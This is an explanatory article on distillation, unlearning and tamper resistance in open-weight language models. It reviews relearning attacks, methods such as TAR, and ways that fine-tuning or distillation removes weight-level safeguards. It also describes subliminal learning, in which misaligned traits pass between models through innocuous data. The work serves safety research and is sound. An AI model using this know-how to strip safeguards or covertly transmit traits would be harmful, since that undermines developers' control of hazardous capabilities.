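# Distillation into fresh networks: how it makes unlearning last and how it removes weight-level safeguards

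## What do distillation, unlearning and tamper resistance mean?

Distillation is a method of training one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers use it mainly to turn large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Researchers also study it for language model safety, because a student copies its teacher's behaviour but not its teacher's weights. If a developer has trained a dangerous capability out of the teacher's outputs, a student that starts from random weights learns the remaining behaviour without picking up most of what is left of the capability in the teacher's weights. The student also doesn't inherit protections that exist only in those weights. Both effects matter most for models whose weights anyone can download.

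### Weights, outputs and open models

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

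q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. The model outputs this whole list of probabilities. To generate text, a program draws one token from the list, adds it to the input and runs the network again.

Pretraining starts from random weights and adjusts them slightly at each step, over a very large body of text, so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that came next. Each step changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, calculated from the gradient, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning is further training of the same kind on much less data, for example to make the model follow instructions or decline dangerous requests.

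A model has open weights when its developer publishes them. Anyone who downloads the weights can run, inspect and retrain the model without asking anyone. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that users of a closed model can at most fine-tune it through a service the provider controls. A developer also cannot recall published weights, which is one reason *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, proposes making openness depend on a risk assessment before release.

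### Distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Their large networks, and groups of networks whose predictions they averaged, performed well but needed too much computation to serve to many users. They thought others had been held back by identifying a network's knowledge with the values of its weights. They proposed treating the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a different network can also learn.

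The ratios between a network's output probabilities carry information about how it generalizes, even when the probabilities are small. A network that classifies pictures may give a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. In distillation, the teacher processes a set of examples, and the student trains on the teacher's full probabilities (the "soft targets") instead of a single correct answer for each example. Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature for both networks during this training so that the small probabilities would count for more. On a standard test of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 errors with ordinary training and 74 when trained with the large network's soft targets.

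To train the student one needs a measure of how far its probabilities lie from the teacher's. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the paper that first tied distillation to lasting unlearning in the form discussed here, use the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ_i p_teacher(i) · log( p_teacher(i) / p_student(i) )

The sum is over all tokens in the vocabulary, and training averages the result over many positions in many texts. For example, if the vocabulary has three tokens and the text so far is "The child has a", the calculation with natural logarithms is as follows.

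| Next token | Teacher | Student | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| fever | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.2355 |
| cough | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.0811 |
| kite | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.0693 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0851 |

Individual terms can be negative, but the sum is never negative and is zero only when the two lists match. At temperature 1, the gradient for each of the student's logits is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which here gives −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit for "fever" and lowers the other two.

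The divergence is called forward because it multiplies each term by the teacher's probability, which makes it asymmetric. If the teacher gives "kite" 0.10 and the student gives it 0.01, putting the difference on "fever", the divergence is 0.146. If teacher and student change places, so that the student overrates "kite" by the same amount, the divergence is 0.073. It therefore penalizes the student more for neglecting something the teacher does than for adding something the teacher avoids. The teacher's weights do not appear in the formula and affect the student only through the probabilities they produce.

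Many people also use "distillation" to mean training the student on text that the teacher has written. The student then receives one sampled token at each position instead of the teacher's list of probabilities. If the sample is "fever", the three gradients in the example become −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2; if it is "kite", they become 0.5, 0.3 and −0.8. Averaged over many samples, they are again −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so both kinds of training push the student towards the same result. Sampled text is a noisier signal, however, and Hinton and colleagues observed that soft targets convey much more information per example, which lets the student train on less data. The choice also depends on access, since someone who has the teacher's weights can compute every probability, while the user of a chat service mostly sees text.

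In the original work the student was smaller than the teacher, but it does not have to be. Lee and colleagues distill into a network with the same design as the teacher. Their purpose requires a fresh student, meaning one whose weights start from random values rather than from a trained model's weights.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen capability but keeps its others. The term comes from privacy protection. If a person has a right to have their records deleted, a company may want a model equivalent to one that never trained on them. In that setting, the forget set is the data to delete and the retain set is the rest of the training data. Exact unlearning aims to produce the same weights as retraining without the deleted records. Approximate unlearning aims for a model whose outputs are statistically similar to those of the retrained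 model.

This scheme does not work well for capabilities, since nobody can list every document that taught a model virology. Instead, the forget set contains examples that demonstrate the unwanted capability, and the retain set contains examples that demonstrate wanted ones. Neither has to come from the original training data. Lee and colleagues call the trained model with both kinds of capability the reference model. They compare the results of unlearning with an oracle model, which they train from scratch on the same data minus everything directly related to the unwanted capability. In one of their experiments, the retain set is English text and the forget set is Korean text, so the reference model has learned both languages while the oracle has learned only English. Such data filtering is the gold standard for removal, but it requires sorting all the pretraining data.

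The simplest unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning. Gradient Difference minimizes the error on the retain set minus the error on the forget set, which trains the model to predict the retain examples well and the forget examples badly. But a model can predict badly and still have the knowledge. A capability is latent if the model does not show it but regains it with little further training, and unlearning that leaves a capability latent only suppresses it. Researchers test for this with a relearning attack, in which they fine-tune the unlearned model on forget data and measure how fast the capability returns. Lee and colleagues repeat the attack at several learning rates and use the highest score from any run. This is sensible because a real attacker would also keep the best result.

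Most experiments on hazardous knowledge measure forgetting with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, a set of four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing dangerous information, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, had experts write questions about knowledge that precedes, borders on or forms a component of hazardous knowledge. Blind guessing yields 25%. A low score suggests that the model lacks knowledge it would need to help with a weapon. Li and colleagues caution that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the pieces into a plan. They describe 4,157 questions, but later work generally uses 3,668, which *ICCU* (2026), a paper on another unlearning method, breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

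*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, the usual test of whether a model keeps its other knowledge after unlearning. It has roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. If a model's score drops after unlearning, the method has damaged knowledge it was not meant to remove.

### Tamper resistance

Hossain and colleagues define tampering as any change to a model's weights or internal representations that can undermine its safeguards. They count it as successful if the model complies with more unsafe requests and keeps most of its general ability. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives such changes.

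*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) defines this more exactly. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if a measure of safety stays high after a broad range of strong attacks on the weights. The model must also remain capable, because overwriting all the weights with noise would make it resistant but useless. The paper limits the attacker to about 500 steps of fine-tuning, reasoning that an attacker who could spend a significant share of the cost of pretraining could train a model without safeguards anyway. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) similarly excludes attackers with the budget to distill the model from its threat model. Whether that exclusion is sound depends on how much cheaper distillation is than training from scratch.

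Safeguards differ in where they lie. Refusal training and unlearning change the outputs, so anyone can observe their effect by putting questions to the model. A weight-level protection lies in how the weights respond to further training, and it can leave the outputs as they were. Rosati and colleagues built an almost pure case. Their method greatly enlarges some of the factors by which chosen layers stretch their inputs, then inserts extra layers that cancel the enlargement. On general benchmarks the altered model scored within about one percentage point of the original. When they fine-tuned it on hazardous material, with a strong enough alteration, training broke down at every learning rate they tried. (They also prove that an informed attacker can undo the alteration by making the model larger.)

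Tamper-resistant training aims to produce this kind of protection by training the model against simulated attacks. In TAR, the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, the developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. The training program then repeatedly fine-tunes the model for 64 steps as an attacker might, measures how much of the safeguard is left, and adjusts the pre-attack weights so that later attacks achieve less. A second term in the objective keeps the model's performance and internal activations on harmless text close to their earlier state. The goal is a set of weights from which fine-tuning on hazardous material makes no useful progress.

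In tests by TAR's developers on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, accuracy on the biology part of WMDP averaged 35.2% after 26 attacks, compared with 64.9% for a model with an earlier unlearning method and 70.5% with no defence. TAR also lowered accuracy on the retained MMLU subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. Others have found the protection weaker. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model at five learning rates. Its accuracy on the biology questions rose back above 60% within about 130 steps at four of them, and stayed near 31% only at the lowest. Hossain and colleagues tested refusal of harmful requests in 21 open models, one of them with TAR, and found at least one highly effective attack on every model.

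### The same function from different weights

Weight-level protection is possible because two networks can compute the same function yet respond differently to further training. A network with one hidden unit is enough to show this. The unit multiplies the input x by a weight u and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A second weight v then multiplies this output. With u = 1 and v = 1, the network returns x for every positive x. With u = 10 and v = 0.1, it returns exactly the same output for every input.

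Each network now takes one training step at x = 1, with a learning rate of 0.1 and an error that falls by one unit for each unit the output rises. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the size of the other weight. In the network with equal weights, u and v both go from 1 to 1.1, and the output becomes 1.21. In the lopsided network, u goes only from 10 to 10.01, while v goes from 0.1 to 1.1, and the output becomes 11.01. Avoiding such overshooting would require much smaller steps, which would slow training.

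Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) show in *Path-SGD* that, in any network built from units of this type, multiplying the weights that lead into a unit by a positive number and dividing those that lead out of it by the same number does not change the function the network computes. Gradient descent, the standard training method, can nevertheless train these equivalent networks differently. When they randomly rescaled a network for handwritten digits in this way, ordinary training did far worse from the rescaled weights than from the original ones. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, use the same rescaling to construct equivalent networks whose error rises arbitrarily steeply around the current weights.

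In these cases the functions are identical, and the difference comes from scale alone. But after unlearning, language models' outputs agree only approximately, and the difference between them may include remnants of what the models once learned. Lee and colleagues trained two networks until both matched the outputs of one oracle model almost perfectly. The network that started from the reference model's weights then regained the unwanted capability much faster than the one that started from random weights.

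## Why does unlearning come undone, and what changes with a freshly initialized student?

A short fine-tuning run might bring back an unlearned capability by teaching it again from scratch, or by uncovering knowledge that unlearning left in the weights. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested which explanation holds in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts the models had supposedly lost, then asked about other facts that nobody could work out from the first group. On those other facts, the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. The fine-tuning data didn't contain the answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

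Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found something similar in image classifiers. Unlearning had lowered accuracy on the forget set to around 50%. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone brought it back to nearly 100%.

Results like these show that particular unlearning methods leave knowledge in the model, but a better method of the same kind might still remove it if it got the model's outputs exactly right. Lee and colleagues tested this first, then asked what happens when a freshly initialized network learns from an unlearned one.

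### Small models with a known history

Lee and colleagues trained their own models, so they knew what data each one was trained on. In the language setting, the reference model has about 100 million weights and follows the design of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. It was trained on 2 billion tokens, half from English web pages and half from Korean ones. The oracle has the same design and was trained on 1 billion English tokens. They tested each model by computing its loss on 500,000 tokens of unseen text in each language. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

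In the arithmetic setting, models with about 300 million weights were trained for 1,000 steps on English text mixed with equations and word problems. The wanted capabilities are addition and subtraction (numbers up to 50), and the unwanted ones are multiplication and division (numbers up to 20, no remainders). For the oracle, more English text replaces the multiplication and division problems. The reference model correctly answered 87.5% of the addition and subtraction problems and 86.75% of the multiplication and division problems.

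The relearning attack is the same for every model in a setting. It runs for 500 steps, which is about 8 million tokens of Korean, or about 2 million tokens of arithmetic problems and English text. Lee and colleagues try ten learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001, and record the attacker's best score every five steps. They describe this attacker as much stronger than those assumed in other unlearning work at the time. Still, 8 million tokens is less than 1% of the Korean text used to train the reference model.

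### Matching the oracle's outputs

The first experiment compares two students of the same oracle, one that starts from the reference model's weights and one that starts from random weights. Both train to match the oracle's probabilities on wanted and unwanted material, and the KL divergence falls almost to zero for both. Each student therefore behaves on Korean text like a model that has never seen Korean.

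Lee and colleagues then attacked both students and the oracle. The student initialized from the reference model's weights regained the unwanted capability much faster than the other two, in both settings and at every learning rate. The fresh student relearned it at about the same pace as the oracle.

The two students started from different weights but had the same design, teacher, training text and loss function, and they faced the same attack. Both matched the oracle's outputs, but only one relearned the capability at the oracle's pace. The other's weights must have held something that affected relearning but didn't show in its outputs. A developer therefore can't establish that a capability is gone by showing that an unlearned model behaves like one that never had it.

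This is the best case for any method that works by fine-tuning a model's outputs. A developer who wants to unlearn something normally has no oracle to copy, and one who had an oracle could release it instead. Real methods have a rougher target, so they should do no better. However, the divergence was close to zero, not exactly zero, and Lee and colleagues measured it on the kinds of text used in training. Relearning speed is also only an indirect sign of what the weights contain.

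A network with three weights shows how identical outputs can hide such a difference. It takes inputs x₁ and x₂ and outputs g·(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). In the reference model w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and g = 1, so the network computes 2x₁ − x₂, which stands for the unwanted capability. Suppose unlearning sets g to 0 and leaves the other weights alone, so that the output is 0 for every input. A fresh student with w₁ = w₂ = 0.1 and g = 0 also outputs 0 for every input, so nobody could tell the two networks apart by their outputs.

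Now an attacker trains both networks on one example, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a correct output of 2. The error is half the squared difference between the actual and correct outputs, and the learning rate is 0.25. Because g is 0, the gradients for w₁ and w₂ are 0 and only g changes. The gradient for g is −2w₁, where −2 is the actual output minus the correct output.

| | Unlearned network | Fresh student |
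|---|---|---|
| Gradient for g | −4 | −0.2 |
| g after one step | 1 | 0.05 |
| Output for the attacker's example (correct: 2) | 2 | 0.005 |
| Output for x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 (correct: −1) | −1 | 0.005 |

One training step restores the unlearned network's whole capability, including an answer the attacker never supplied. Deeb and Roger observed this kind of recovery with facts. After the same step, the fresh student still has nearly everything to learn. Language models have no single weight like g, but the example shows how fine-tuning can reconnect a capability that is still there instead of building it again.

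Many researchers still define successful unlearning as matching the oracle. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (Luong and Chen, 2026) uses this definition, and its theory describes a case in which matching the oracle might be enough. In this case, the model learned the unwanted facts during fine-tuning, and the developer still has the weights from before. The paper's method, SHIFT, makes a temporary copy of the model, moves the copy's weights part of the way back to those earlier values, and briefly retrains it on the retain set. What the copy lost and did not regain should be what only the forget set had taught. SHIFT extrapolates from the change in the copy to estimate the oracle's probabilities, distills them into the current model, and repeats the process.

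Luong and Chen prove that this distillation would produce the oracle's weights as well as its outputs if a model's outputs changed in exact proportion to its weights. Real fine-tuning only roughly fits that assumption. In one test on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors, their estimate captured about 80% of the true gap between the model and the oracle on the forgotten answers. They report that SHIFT stays near the oracle even under relearning attacks.

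This doesn't contradict the result of Lee and colleagues, because the starting points differ. SHIFT relies on weights from before the model learned the unwanted facts. In the language setting, the reference model had been learning Korean since the start of its training, so its only weights from before then are the random initial ones. A fresh student also starts from random weights.

### Three ways to suppress a capability

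In their second experiment, Lee and colleagues replace the oracle with teachers that a developer could make in practice. They use three existing methods to make the reference model unlearn either Korean or multiplication and division. Each method minimizes a sum of two terms, one for the forget set and one for the retain set.

Gradient Difference, or GradDiff, uses the ordinary prediction loss for both, with the sign reversed for the forget set:

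L = −L_forget + L_retain

The forget term has no natural end, since the loss on Korean can always rise further.

Maximizing Entropy, or MaxEnt, keeps the same retain term but gives the forget term a definite target:

L = L_uniform + L_retain

L_uniform is a KL divergence between the model's token probabilities on forget data and a uniform distribution. It is zero when the model assigns every token the same probability.

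Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, comes from the paper that introduced the WMDP benchmark. It acts on the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass on to one another:

L = L_misdirect + L_preserve

For forget data, the first term is the squared distance between the model's activations at chosen layers and a fixed vector with a random direction. For retain data, the second term is the squared distance between the model's activations and those it had before unlearning. Training therefore scrambles how the model processes Korean while limiting changes to how it processes English. This also changes the model's outputs on Korean, although the objective doesn't include them.

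All three procedures are short. In the language setting, GradDiff and MaxEnt ran for 100 steps and RMU for 500. Lee and colleagues tried eight learning rates for each method to find the best trade-off between forgetting and retaining. The table shows GradDiff and MaxEnt at the highest rate tried, which is the rate they chose for MaxEnt. It also converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token.

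| Method and language | Loss before | Loss after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt, Korean | 3.47 | 12.38 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 238,000 |
| MaxEnt, English | 4.94 | 4.99 | 1 in 139 | 1 in 147 |
| GradDiff, Korean | 3.47 | 35.13 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| GradDiff, English | 4.94 | 5.08 | 1 in 139 | 1 in 160 |

(The starting losses for the two languages aren't comparable, because the tokenizer divides them into pieces differently.)

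Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. A model that made every token equally likely would give the correct one a probability of 1 in 256,000, for a loss of ln(256,000), or about 12.45. After MaxEnt, the Korean loss is 12.38, which is 0.07 lower. The correct token is about 7% more probable than under uniform guessing, whereas before unlearning it was about 8,000 times more probable. A loss near 12.45 doesn't by itself prove that the probabilities are uniform, since a model could reach the same average by being sometimes right and sometimes badly wrong. But MaxEnt trains directly for uniform probabilities, so it probably came close to producing them. English prediction barely changed.

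GradDiff pushes the correct Korean token far below chance. Luong and Chen found the same tendency to overshoot on TOFU. They tested six suppression methods at five learning rates, using a measure that is 0 for the oracle and positive when the forget set is less familiar to the model than unseen text. Five of the six reached or passed the oracle's level within that range, and GradDiff and RMU had already passed it at a learning rate of 0.00002. How far such a method suppresses the forget set depends on its training time and learning rate.

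RMU did worse than the other two on these small models. Even at the lowest learning rate, English loss rose from 4.94 to 5.46 while Korean loss reached only 7.27, and higher rates damaged English much more. In arithmetic, MaxEnt reduced accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.75% to 1.25%, and accuracy on addition and subtraction was 79.5% afterward. With RMU, accuracy was 6.75% on multiplication and division and 61.5% on addition and subtraction.

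### Distilling the suppressed model

Lee and colleagues next use each unlearned model as the teacher of a freshly initialized student with the same architecture. They call the combination Unlearn-and-Distill. The student trains on the reference model's pretraining text for as many steps as the original pretraining took. They don't filter this text, so in the language setting half of it is Korean.

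A student can be trained on a billion tokens of Korean without learning the language, because distillation uses the text only as input and trains the student to match the teacher's predictions. After MaxEnt, the teacher assigns nearly equal probabilities to all 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary when given Korean text, and the student learns to do the same, whatever the next word actually is. The student still learns from the teacher's useful predictions on English text.

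The three-weight network behaves the same way. Its unlearned version outputs 0 for every input, so a student trained on those outputs gets no information about the values 2 and −1. Any values of w₁ and w₂ match the outputs as long as g is 0.

Lee and colleagues then ran the relearning attack on the unlearned models, their distilled students and models trained on filtered data. The models that were only unlearned quickly regained what had been removed, which was Korean in one setting and multiplication and division in the other. The distilled students relearned substantially more slowly for all three unlearning methods in both settings, and some relearned at nearly the same rate as the models trained on filtered data. The ranking was the same when Lee and colleagues averaged over learning rates instead of using the attacker's best one. The weakest result came from distilling the RMU model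 in the arithmetic setting, though it was still a marked improvement over RMU alone. Lee and colleagues suggest that RMU's poor initial trade-off in that setting was responsible.

In practice, unlearning followed by distillation requires less labelling than data filtering. Lee and colleagues report needing labels for less than 0.01% of the data for unlearning, and the distillation needed none. But the developer has to train a model from scratch a second time.

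The oracle-matching experiment also shows that the benefit comes from distilling into weights that never had the capability. Distilling into the old weights left the capability easy to recover.

### Why the old weights relearn quickly

Lee and colleagues think unlearning comes undone because it suppresses a capability but leaves information about it in the weights, as earlier researchers had argued. The paper's lead author, Bruce Lee, develops this explanation in a personal essay, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*. In his account, training finds weights that are useful for prediction, and the same weights support many behaviours at once, so capabilities aren't stored in separate pieces that one could cut out. Most unlearning methods change these weights very little. When an attacker fine-tunes the model, the easiest way to reduce the error is to reconnect the suppressed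 behaviour to the structure that still supports it.

A fresh student has to build all of its structure from the teacher's outputs. If those outputs contain no Korean, training doesn't push the student to build the structure that Korean needs. An attacker then has to teach it Korean roughly as they would teach the oracle.

This explanation fits both experiments well, although neither involved looking inside the networks for the structure. Lee and colleagues infer it from the speed of relearning. Lee also acknowledges that he has no formal argument for why fine-tuning must take the easy route, and relies on the consistency of the evidence.

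In the essay he goes further than the paper. He suspects that no method can robustly remove a capability after training with anything like the small amount of compute that made unlearning attractive. He thinks a developer must either keep the network from ever learning the capability or damage it enough to destroy the structure behind that capability. Damage alone isn't enough, in his view, because the developer must still restore the wanted abilities and check that the unwanted one doesn't come back. Starting again from random weights is the most complete form of damage, and resetting the weights only in part takes less compute.

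### Evidence from other groups

No other group appears to have repeated either experiment. Several have published results relevant to parts of the argument, and these results support the claim about outputs more clearly than they support Lee's broader suspicion.

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) compared unlearned versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 with a version that had never trained on the forget data. They used TOFU and measured extraction strength, which is higher when a model reproduces the forgotten answers more readily. The table shows their results for the model with 3 billion weights, before and after an attack with a mixture of forget and retain data. Utility is a combined score for the abilities the model should keep.

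| Model | Utility before attack | Extraction strength before | Extraction strength after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on forget data | 0.658 | 0.064 | 0.082 |
| GradDiff | 0.584 | 0.195 | 0.553 |
| RMU | 0.664 | 0.054 | 0.755 |
| Forget–Retain Pruning | 0.499 | 0.068 | 0.147 |

Before the attack, the RMU model reproduced slightly less of the forgotten material than the model that had never been trained on it, but afterwards it reproduced far more. This result, which used larger models, different data and a different measure, agrees with the oracle-matching experiment. The comparison is looser, because the two models matched on one score and not on all their outputs.

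Chen and colleagues also attacked the models using only retain data. In the 1-billion-weight version, the RMU model's extraction strength rose from 0.105 to 0.412, while the model trained without the forget data stayed at about 0.063. As with Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers, the attack data can't have supplied the missing answers.

Forget–Retain Pruning, the last row of the table, is Chen and colleagues' own method. It sets to zero the weights that matter much more for the forget data than for the retain data. They reason that fine-tuning changes a weight only if the data activates the input that feeds it, so an attacker who has only retain data can't restore a weight whose input is active only on the forgotten material. They note that this argument is weaker if the attacker also has forget data. In practice the method still held up fairly well against such an attacker, but its utility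 was 0.499, compared with 0.658 for the model that had never seen the forget data.

They also tested Siddiqui and colleagues' proposal that resistance depends on how far unlearning moves the weights. An older pruning method moved the same model's weights slightly further than their method did (192 compared with 182), but extraction strength after the attack was 0.443 with the older method and 0.147 with theirs. A fresh student's weights are also far from the reference model's, but this result suggests that distance alone doesn't explain its resistance. The contents of the remaining weights seem to matter more.

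Two other papers describe methods that work on an existing model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) tests one that targets minor components of the model's internal representations. It compares models that scored almost the same on the forgotten questions before the fine-tuning attack and had lost similar amounts of general performance. After the attack, the models with the added method recovered less of the held-out knowledge on both datasets in that comparison.

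*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) offers a different explanation, that unlearning becomes reversible when it disturbs the rest of the model. In the 50 unlearning runs it reports, each followed by the same attack, forgetting survived if it took place while the loss on the retain set was still within 0.1% of its starting value. Forgetting that took place after the loss had passed that limit was usually reversible. If this explanation is right, sufficiently careful unlearning could last without a fresh student.

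These results make Lee's suspicion that no method will work look premature. They don't refute it, because none compares a repaired model with a freshly distilled one, and they concern collections of facts rather than a whole language or a type of arithmetic. Lee and colleagues' runs suggest a way to test the two explanations against each other. The MaxEnt run they later attacked had raised English loss by 1.1%, well over the 0.1% limit, so its forgetting should be easy to reverse under either explanation. Another MaxEnt run, with a quarter of the learning rate, ended with English loss only 0.08% higher and Korean loss at 11.70. If the limit also applies to their models, the model from that run should resist relearning without any distillation, whereas under Lee's explanation it should relearn about as quickly as the rest.

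## What can still pass from the teacher to the student?

A fresh student learns from the teacher's probabilities, so it can learn any part of a capability that unlearning has not removed from them. Developers usually check unlearning with a test score, which can miss much of what a student could learn.

### Incomplete unlearning

In the arithmetic experiment by Lee and colleagues, the RMU model had forgotten less multiplication and division than the MaxEnt model, and its student relearned faster. Accuracy may understate the difference between these teachers, because it measures only whether a model's answer is correct. A teacher that answers 7 × 8 with 54 scores zero, even if 56 was a close second choice. A student trained on the full probabilities still learns that 56 is a good candidate. MaxEnt guards against this by setting a target for the probabilities on forget data, which RMU doesn't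 do. The RMU student may have relearned faster because its teacher forgot less, because RMU controls the probabilities less tightly, or both. Stopping one method at several depths of forgetting and distilling each result would help separate these explanations.

### Leakage through harmless text

A teacher can also reveal a capability while processing harmless text. Addie Foote, who ran the experiments with Lee, gives the example of a company with one public data center and one secret one. Suppose the public one is in Oslo and the secret one is in Turin. The developer deletes every document that mentions Turin but keeps the sentence "The company's data center is in Oslo". The table shows invented probabilities for the last word of that sentence.

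| Next word | Ordinary training on the sentence | Original teacher | Partly unlearned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 1 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Turin | 0 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 other towns together | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The other towns average 0.0001 each, so the original teacher makes Turin 3,000 times as probable as a typical town. After partial unlearning, Turin is still 200 times as probable. Oslo is the most probable answer in every column, so checking only the teacher's top answer would reveal nothing wrong.

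Suppose a student gives Turin a probability of 0.0001. The gradient for Turin's logit is the student's probability minus the target. With ordinary training the gradient is 0.0001, which lowers the logit slightly. With the original teacher it is −0.2999, and with the partly unlearned one −0.0199. Both teachers therefore raise the logit, so the student learns about Turin from a sentence that doesn't mention it. Training on text sampled from the partly unlearned teacher would have the same effect more slowly, since Turin would appear in about one sample in 50.

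Foote and the other researchers found this problem in small tests with TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They unlearned a small teacher's ability to tell stories involving trees, then distilled it into a small student. The student remained vulnerable to relearning attacks, which they say data filtering would have prevented. In a related test, they removed the forget data from the distillation text but left the teacher's predictions unchanged. The student still did well on the forget data. The same filtering worked when they used it to separate Korean from English.

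The difference probably lies in how much the contexts overlap. The teacher can predict a tree at many points in a story about a squirrel or a park, even where another word follows, but it would seldom predict Korean in English text. The researchers gave no figures for the TinyStories tests, so the tests show that leakage can defeat the method but not how often it would.

### Does unlearning act as a hidden filter?

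Fabien Roger, who with Aghyad Deeb had found unlearned facts still present in model weights, doubts that unlearning before distillation differs much from filtering out harmful text. As he understands RMU, the unlearned model roughly produces noise when text looks harmful and otherwise predicts as before. Distilling it would then resemble using a classifier to skip harmful text and distilling the original model on the rest. The main gain would be using one model as both classifier and teacher, and Roger thinks a purpose-built classifier might do better.

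If he is right, RMU doesn't solve the data-center problem. The unlearned teacher would make the same predictions on the harmless sentence as the original, so it would still give Turin a probability of 0.30, and the student would learn to do the same.

Foote replied that filtering changes the text, while unlearning changes the predictions the student learns from. Foote also expects the small changes that unlearning makes on harmless text to matter a lot. Roger answered that RMU probably makes almost no such changes, though he was only about 60% sure. The researchers had not tested this.

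Lee added that unlearning starts from behaviour a developer has observed in a trained model, whereas filtering requires the developer to predict which documents will produce that behaviour. Roger didn't think this helped much. Because unlearning is shallow, a model that no longer helps with a dangerous request may still make useful predictions on the relevant training text, and the student receives those predictions.

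Lee's small models fit Roger's rule poorly, since RMU also worsened their English and their addition and subtraction. However, that may just be damage that has no particular effect on leaks. The rule may suit larger models better, since in the Llama 3.2 tests described earlier, the RMU model kept its other abilities about as well as a model that had never seen the forget data.

An experiment with two fresh students could settle this. One would learn from the RMU model on all the text. The other would use the RMU model only as a classifier, training on noise where the RMU model's predictions differ sharply from the original model's and learning from the original model everywhere else. If both students then relearned at the same speed, Roger would be right. If the first relearned more slowly, the RMU model's small changes on harmless text would be helping to slow relearning. The test would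 need overlapping contexts like the tree stories, since both students would probably do well with Korean and English.

### Subliminal learning

The harmless sentence in the data-center example is at least about the same company. In 2025, Alex Cloud, who co-authored Lee's paper, and other colleagues reported that a trait can also pass through data with no apparent connection to it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

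*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment and repeats it with open models. The teacher is a language model instructed to love cats. It continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a program discards any continuation containing anything but numbers and separators. The researchers then fine-tune another copy of the model, without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, this student sometimes names the cat. In one setting, numbers from a teacher instructed to love wolves raised the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. Cloud and colleagues also reported that misaligned behaviour transferred.

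They found no such transfer between models that had started from different random weights, and they proved a theorem that helps explain why a shared start matters. Suppose that teacher and student both start from the weights θ₀, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. Its outputs on any chosen text then change by approximately JΔ_T, where J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student trains to match the teacher on that text, with squared error and learning rate η, its first step is

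Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

and the overlap between the two changes is

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. If the teacher's change was a single gradient step towards loving cats, then to a first approximation the student's error on that objective can't rise, and it will usually fall. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives a similar result for one training step on one example.

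An example with two weights and one output shows why the shared start matters. Let J = (1, 2) and Δ_T = (0.3, −0.1), so the teacher's output rises by 0.1. A student with the teacher's starting weights moves by η times (0.1, 0.2), and the overlap with the teacher's change is 0.01η. A student with other starting weights has a different J, for example (−1, 2). To close the same gap of 0.1, it moves by η times (−0.1, 0.2). The overlap is then −0.05η, so matching the teacher's output moves this student away from the teacher's change.

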